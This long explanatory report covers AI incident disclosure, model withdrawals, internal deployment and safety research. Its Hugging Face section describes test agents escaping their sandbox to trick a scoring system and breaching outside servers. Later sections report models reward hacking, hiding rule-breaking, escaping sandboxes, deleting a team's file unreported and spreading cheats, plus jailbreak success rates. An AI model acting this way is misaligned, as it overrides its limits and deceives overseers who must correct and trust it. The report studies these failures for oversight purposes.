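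That figure sounds worse than it is, because the filings exist to tell investors about financial risks, and a company might have told customers or a regulator instead. It also leaves out companies that did not file with the commission, which for most of this period included OpenAI and Anthropic. The types of risk the companies warned about are more informative. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to news and elections. A company has a financial reason to disclose the risk of system failures, because it may have to pay for them.

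Disclosure can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after owners had to include their safety records in financial filings. But an AI company that reports its own failures when its rivals do not will look like the most dangerous in the industry. Some laws now require reports of the worst incidents, but mostly to officials, so other developers may not learn from them.

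The gap in reporting is even bigger for near misses. Pilots can report them in confidence, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Near misses matter most for catastrophes, because they may be the only warning.

The databases can't show which corrections work either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies press-reported responses to thousands of incidents, from product restrictions and lawsuits to plain denial, which can prolong the harm by delaying correction. The study did not check whether companies had carried out the measures they announced, or whether the measures had helped. Nobody can yet look up, for example, how often banned users return.

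### Grok: a delay that everyone could see

Sometimes a company is slow to act on a widely known problem. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's built-in chatbot, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers. This discouraged casual abuse and made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still misuse it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, about three weeks after the trend began, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

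The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day. Some 23,000 of the total appeared to show children. The group has long been in conflict with X, and an estimate from a sample could be quite inaccurate, but even a tenth of that number would mean about 27,000 more sexualised images for each day of indecision.

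X ran the model, could see the images on its own site, and could have switched the feature off on the first day. Its correction was also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January, after X had announced the limits, found that it still often produced such pictures. X also had no way to recall the images people had already saved and shared.

### Fable 5: a withdrawal within hours

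Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

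The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the directive a misunderstanding. The company later said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern, which makes the two positions hard to compare.

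Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

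Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks over a flaw that may have been minor, while X took almost as long to stop something plainly harmful. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but deciding when to do it is much harder, and nobody had agreed on how bad a flaw must be to justify withdrawal. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop.

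Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Such a scale could have helped in June, but the companies writing it are also the ones that would have to withdraw their models.

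### Copies that nobody can recall

All these corrections depend on the developer running the model. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working even after the developer updates the original, and the developer can't see how people use it or ban them. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to hosted models for this reason, and called the restrictions largely unenforceable for open ones.

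Suppose that 100 million of the 500 million daily conversations in the earlier example take place on downloaded copies. The total for the first 14 days is still 700 harms. The fix then stops 40 harms a day on the hosted version, but the copies go on causing 10 a day. If people keep using the copies at the same rate, the copies will cause another 3,510 harms by the end of the first year, five times as many as happened before the fix. Detecting the problem eight days sooner would prevent 320 deaths or injuries on the hosted version and none on the copies.

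Some copies would get the fix. Many businesses use open-weight models through large cloud companies, which could replace the faulty version if the developer asked, and other users would move to newer models in time. Stein and colleagues point out that these cloud companies can also monitor use, so the main gap in monitoring is people who run the model on their own machines. Anyone planning a serious crime has a good reason to run it that way.

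Open weights have advantages too. Outside researchers can study the model closely and may find faults that its developer missed. A hospital running its own copy would not have lost access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did. Whether these benefits justify the loss of control depends on what the model can do, and the developer has to decide before it releases the weights because it can't recall them afterwards. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer loses control in the same way without having chosen to.

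### Learning through staged release

Developers can reply that they have to release models to learn what is wrong with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature. If nobody can foresee the problems, it makes sense to start with a few users, fix what they find, and then expand. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published successively larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse. Each release was irreversible, though, because OpenAI published the weights.

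In the earlier example, suppose the developer first releases the model to 1 per cent of conversations. The model then causes one harm every two days. If detection and repair still take 14 days, the total is 7 harms instead of 700.

But if the developer needs ten reports to recognise the problem, and people report one harm in 50, it will still take 500 harms to notice. At 1 per cent of the traffic, that would take nearly three years. No company would wait that long. After a quiet month it would probably conclude that the model was safe and release it to everyone. So although a small release is good at catching common faults, it will be poor at catching rare ones unless the first users report problems far more reliably than the public does.

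A small trial before full release also misses harms that users enjoy. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users did well in its small trial, perhaps because people like praise. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, longer than the trial lasts. Criminals have no reason to reveal their best methods during a trial when they can wait for the full release.

Staged release works best when the harm appears quickly, people can trace it to the model, each case is small, and the developer can undo the change. Buggy code, rude answers and clumsy refusals usually meet these conditions. For private harms, such as those in the chatbot lawsuits, staged release helps only if someone follows up with users and their families. For a biological attack, it reveals the danger too late, because the first case could kill thousands of people.

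Even then, limiting who gets a dangerous model first can be worthwhile. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners so that they could use it to defend against cyberattacks. Criminals without access can't misuse the model, and defenders have time to repair their software. The benefit comes mostly from keeping the model away from people, and it lasts only until a rival releases something similar or someone steals the weights. Staged release also doesn't protect against a model that does damage inside the company before the first stage begins.

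## What can go wrong before a model is released?

Most of the safeguards described so far take effect when a developer releases a model. But a model can act before then, during training, testing and use by the developer's employees.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the models a company uses internally differ from those it offers to the public. Internal models often have fewer safeguards, and some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They can also have much more access. An internal research agent might be able to change the code on its developer's servers, which a public chatbot cannot do, as well as start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies also use internal models for some of their most valuable work, including helping to design the next model, so a flaw in one model could affect its successors.

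Each of these choices can be sensible. Someone who wants to know how well a model can hack has to switch off its refusals, or the test will measure the refusals instead. But then a capable model is working on a dangerous task without its usual protections.

Companies also have reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build a better model, which helps even more with the next. The company might gain more by using the model than by selling access to it and showing rivals what it can do.

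When a released model misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. But outsiders usually know only what a developer tells them about its internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must send regulators their trial plans before testing starts. Internal models can also change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect, so an assessment may soon be out of date.

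### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered other companies' systems. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

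Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and the 17 July exchange appears in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
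| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| **5 July** | The security team opens an incident after an internal service fails, makes repairs, and lets testing resume |
| **8–13 July** | Agents get out of the test environment again and break into Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
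| **17 July** | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| **19 July** | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| **20 July** | OpenAI discovers that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses its role |
| **26 August** | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside groups publish a review |

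The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a few accounts on other services and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face said early on that it had no evidence of changes to its public models. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was lucky the agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

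OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this earlier. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what a team had seen in May, so they let the tests restart. On 27 June, the on-call staff made the wrong decision even though they had the right alert. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

The company also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had weaker safeguards on the internal model than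 on its public ones, even though the internal model was more dangerous.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored work uses. That is a substantial amount, and a company under pressure might be tempted to skip monitoring for models it considers harmless. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools.

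OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it, since they could not have shown that the alert was false, but only if the system had ranked the alert among the most serious.

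### How well did OpenAI police itself?

OpenAI's openness counts in favour of self-regulation, although its first disclosure is fairly weak evidence. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so staying silent would have been very risky for OpenAI. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

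The technical report is better evidence because in it OpenAI described its own mistakes in May and June, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. OpenAI was also under outside pressure to publish. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had publicly asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week. Still, many companies in that position would have published less.

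OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. The two groups counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

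But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three missed chances came earlier, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and why they carried on. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the agents' instructions, which might help outsiders judge how predictable the agents' behaviour was.

In the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. These few known cases do not show how often tests go wrong. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that companies have run similar tests for years. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they have run or how many escapes went unnoticed.

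The incident also can't show that a regulator would have done better. Regulated companies miss warnings too, and an inspector might have made the same decision on 27 June. No one has shown that OpenAI kept the test running to save time or money. OpenAI has admitted misjudgement and poor communication, so the case is stronger evidence for the critics' claim that developers take too few precautions than for their explanation of why.

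The attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can hurt outsiders before its developer releases it. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. It discovered the attack before OpenAI did, but a less capable victim might have taken much longer.

### Had the model reached "Critical"?

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company undertakes to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, there are two ways for a model to get there:

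- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened", or well-defended, targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Several critics thought the July model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a "plain reading" supported that conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

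OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. On 7 August it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, the level below Critical. It did not mention the prototype by name. On 1 September it said that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack, was the first it had designated Critical. This implies that the prototype was never rated Critical, but OpenAI did not explain why in either statement.

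The framework's wording settles part of the dispute. It covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones, so the prototype was not exempt just because OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI also commits to considering all the available evidence when it rates a model, which surely includes a real break-in.

The critics' case is weak on the first definition, because a handful of victims is not clearly "many" critical systems. Johnson himself doubted whether the flaws covered every level of severity. The second definition fits much better. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they used previously unknown flaws, which the framework lists as an example of a novel operation. OpenAI could still reply that Hugging Face was not "hardened", which the threshold doesn't define. The critics' reading seems more natural, but OpenAI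 rates its own models, so they can't appeal to anyone outside the company.

The two sides had already argued about the framework in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High for cybersecurity. The framework lists protection against misaligned behaviour as a requirement for large-scale internal use of such a model. OpenAI said this requirement applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. That condition appears in the framework's description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so each side had some support in the text. In July, Johnson observed that the models behind the attack clearly met the condition.

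A Critical rating might not have changed much in July, since OpenAI deactivated the prototype and slowed other work anyway. The rating matters more for future cases, because if OpenAI can avoid a halt by interpreting a word narrowly, outsiders can't count on the company to halt when it is less alarmed than it was that month.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is more encouraging. The company slowed the model's development when it could not rule out the Critical level, and it voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So the framework did lead to a delay. But some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and 25 days after raising the concern, OpenAI declared its own safeguards good enough for release.

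Anthropic took a different view of its models that August, saying it would not need to pause work on the most capable ones if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models may have been less dangerous, or its standard less strict. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because each company was applying its own rules to its own evidence.

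### Is a model safer if it stays inside the company?

By November, some employees doubted that any safeguards would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many staff no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the possible consequences of release also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

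OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

These accounts are hard to judge because the sources were anonymous, nobody knows what share of the staff agrees with them, and outsiders can't examine the models. Critics call such warnings hype meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that favours them, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That explanation fits a chief executive's speech better than employees' accusations against their own executives, though employees often own shares too. Some employees have also spoken publicly. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned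 they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

One option under debate was for companies to keep future frontier models in-house and sell only products made with the models' help. This would reduce some risks far more than others.

| Risk | Likely effect of keeping a model internal |
|---|---|
| **Misuse by the public** | Much lower, because strangers cannot send the model requests |
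| **Theft of the weights** | Little change, because a thief could still steal them |
| **Misuse by employees** | No lower, and higher if the internal version has fewer safeguards |
| **Harmful actions by the model itself** | Lower if the company isolates the model, higher if it gives the model more access than a customer would |
| **Faults that nobody notices** | Higher, because users and outside researchers cannot report them |
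| **One company gaining too much power** | Higher, because only that company can use the model |

Keeping a model away from the public prevents a lot of potential harm if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less if the danger is that the model might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so a promise to keep it internal would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic conceded in its reply to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

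Keeping models internal also makes it harder for the public to know how capable AI has become. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could use internal models to gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing. More than a year before the July incident, they recommended that before using a model internally, a company test whether it covertly pursues its own aims and give the government a system card for it. They also recommended limiting which employees have access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes regular reports on internal models, some public and some only for regulators.

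Companies already publish a little of this information. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), employees were using it heavily to write code and generate data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Without Anthropic's report, outsiders would probably not have known the model existed.

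## Are robustness, interpretability and controllability neglected?

A developer needs good evidence that a model is safe, whether it sells the model or keeps it in-house. Critics say developers lack this evidence because robustness, interpretability and controllability are all still too weak, and that developers invest too little in improving them. Weak results do not prove neglect. For example, governments and companies have spent heavily on cancer research for decades, and people still die of cancer because it is hard to cure.

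A hard problem can look just like a neglected one. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and every $100 million of safety research halves the remaining risk. A developer that would pay for the whole disaster should buy three rounds of research, which reduce the expected loss by $500 million, $250 million and $125 million. A fourth round would save only $62.5 million, less than it costs, so the developer should stop there even though an expected loss of $125 million remains.

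| | Cost of halving the risk | Share of the loss the developer pays | Research it buys | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvable problem, careful developer** | $100 million | All | $300 million | $125 million |
| **Neglected problem** | $100 million | A tenth | None | $1 billion |
| **Hard problem** | $1 billion | All | None | $1 billion |

Both developers buy nothing, but for different reasons. The neglectful developer declines the first round because it would save only $50 million of its own money, and the developer with the hard problem declines because even the first round costs twice what it saves. An outsider would see the same empty budget and the same danger in both cases. Making developers pay for more of the harm would fix the neglect but would not make the hard problem any easier, so the developer facing that problem should look for a cheaper method or withhold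 the model.

So it matters whether more effort would help. One sign that it would is that some developers do much better than others with similar models. Another is that results improve soon after a company starts trying. In their review of AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues similarly distinguish problems that scientists have not agreed how to solve from those that remain open because companies fail to apply an agreed solution.

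### Robustness

If a model's safeguards were robust, a regulator could treat its refusals in testing as good evidence of how it would respond to criminals after release. Researchers usually measure robustness by the share of attacks that succeed or by how long a skilled attacker takes to get past the safeguards.

Skilled attackers now need much longer to get past the safeguards of at least some models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts took about 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to get past the newer model's. But AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

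More recent rates come from Gray Swan. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest in November 2026, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 230 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra, and 6 against Nvidia's model.

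Some attackers are far better than others. Gray Swan's contest figures for 26 models cover 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. Only 1,179 of these people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Present safeguards therefore probably stop most people who try casually, while a skilled minority gets through repeatedly.

A regulator could use such figures to compare products and estimate how much work an attacker faces. But the figures do not show that every attack will fail, and a regulator would want that assurance for biological weapons, where one success could be enough. Gray Swan has paid contestants over $1 million in prizes, but a hostile government could spend much more.

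Robustness also means working properly in unfamiliar conditions, not just under attack. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that larger models were more robust in some ways but no better, or even worse, in others. Developers therefore can't assume that the next model will fix the last one's weaknesses.

### Interpretability

Tests show how a model behaves in situations that testers think of. With interpretability, a regulator could learn why the model behaves that way. For example, a model might refuse to help with a virus because it recognises the danger, or only because the request contains a particular word. In the second case, a criminal could get help by choosing a different word.

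Researchers test an explanation of a model's behaviour by using it to predict what the model will do, or by altering the part they think is responsible and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They also run exercises in which one team trains a model to pursue a secret goal and another team tries to discover it.

A language model contains a huge number of artificial neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, called its activation. Researchers have generally thought that a typical neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore built extra software to separate these mixtures into individual concepts.

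However, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in autumn 2026, that most neurons make sense individually. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. For instance, a neuron might produce positive numbers for legal language and negative ones for recipes, and each signal would be clear on its own.

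Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still represent different concepts in different texts, but a researcher studying a single text would rarely have to work out which one applied. If these findings hold for the largest models, researchers may be able to interpret many neurons directly, which would make interpretability research cheaper.

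Explaining each part of a system does not guarantee that the whole works as intended. An engineer can know what every transistor on a chip does without knowing whether the program running on it has a bug. A model's behaviour likewise depends on how its neurons work together. If a behaviour involves 20 neurons, and researchers have an independent 90 per cent chance of understanding each one, they have only about a 12 per cent chance of understanding all 20.

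Researchers infer a neuron's main function from the text they have studied, which may not include the rare situations that would worry a regulator most. Failing to find a mechanism for deceiving people would also not show that a model was honest, because the mechanism could be in the tenth of the neurons that nobody has explained, or in an unexpected combination of the others.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less ambitious. According to the Future of Life Institute, the team announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards "pragmatic" methods, judged by their success at practical tasks. It noted that even a very incomplete understanding of a model had helped researchers uncover its secret goals.

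Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if Anthropic succeeds, a regulator would have to worry about the problems the tools miss. Reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index also objected that "detection is not prevention". A company that finds a dangerous goal inside a model still has to remove it, and then make sure the goal is gone and not just hidden.

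### Controllability

Regulators want assurance that people can restrict, correct or stop a model whenever they choose. It would be unsafe to test this by giving a very powerful model a chance to escape, so researchers mostly measure less serious failures to follow instructions.

One of these is reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score without properly doing what its user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from Gray Swan's tests, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

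In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on 25 scenarios of this kind. The table shows eight of them, including some from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
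| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent means little, but the one between 1 and 60 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

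Models from the leading companies have done worse on other tests. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. CyberScoop reported that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and the researchers suspected that the cheating came from how developers train the models.

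Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough to prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A regulator who relied on the raw score would have misjudged both the models' abilities and their obedience. A strict instruction that warned of automatic failure for cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models an instruction made cheating more common.

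AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests for behaviour more serious than cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests before its release, with its filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the latter of which took part in the Hugging Face incident. Two months later, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. The results may differ because OpenAI improved the model in between, or because a model can behave well on ordinary office tasks and recklessly in a hacking test.

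Anthropic has very quickly reduced one kind of disobedience in its models. It tests whether they use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the improvement, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gave the rates. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, used outside passwords or files in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 in November. The result presumably matters for Fable 5.2 too, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

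Models may behave better than usual when they suspect they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. A low failure rate can also produce many failures if a model does enough work. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 gives them a similar opportunity to break out. If they took 3.1 per cent of those opportunities, they would break out about three times a day.

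Agents also work in teams, where cheating can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so once they had access to a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if that cheat had been successful. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents exposed to a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how much they will cheat when they work together.

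METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside the laboratory in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone or tried to avoid detection. These cases show that the problem is real, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases people missed.

None of these results directly shows whether a model will let people switch it off. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a September draft that requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Microsoft was not yet using it in training, so it is not evidence of how the company's models behave. Microsoft intended a revised version to guide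 development from 2027.

Meta has made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. The Future of Life Institute reports that under Meta's April 2026 framework, the company will publish a description of how each frontier system should behave, including that it should accept shutdown, and then report how closely the system follows the description.

People must also be monitoring a model to stop it in time. The institute found no public plan for monitoring internal use of models at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, although Z.ai told the institute that it logs and analyses all such use. None of the nine companies in the index had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of its models. This helps explain why no company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

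### Papers, staff and money

Companies could be doing everything they reasonably can and still get these results. Knowing what share of their resources goes to safety would help, but developers rarely publish it, so outsiders have to rely on indirect measures.

One substitute is the number of research papers. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, but that estimate is now old. It is also of little use for judging frontier developers, because the total includes papers on subjects such as recognising crop diseases in photographs. The Future of Life Institute has more useful figures. It extended a list of companies' technical research relevant to extreme risks, compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch.

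| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| **OpenAI** | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| **Meta** | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *All nine* | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

The total barely grew between 2024 and 2025, but at the pace of early 2026 the companies would publish about 58 papers this year. Four companies have published none, including xAI, now part of SpaceX, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Yet Google DeepMind has published 40 papers and one of its models cheated even more often than Grok, so a company that does good research may not apply it to everything it sells.

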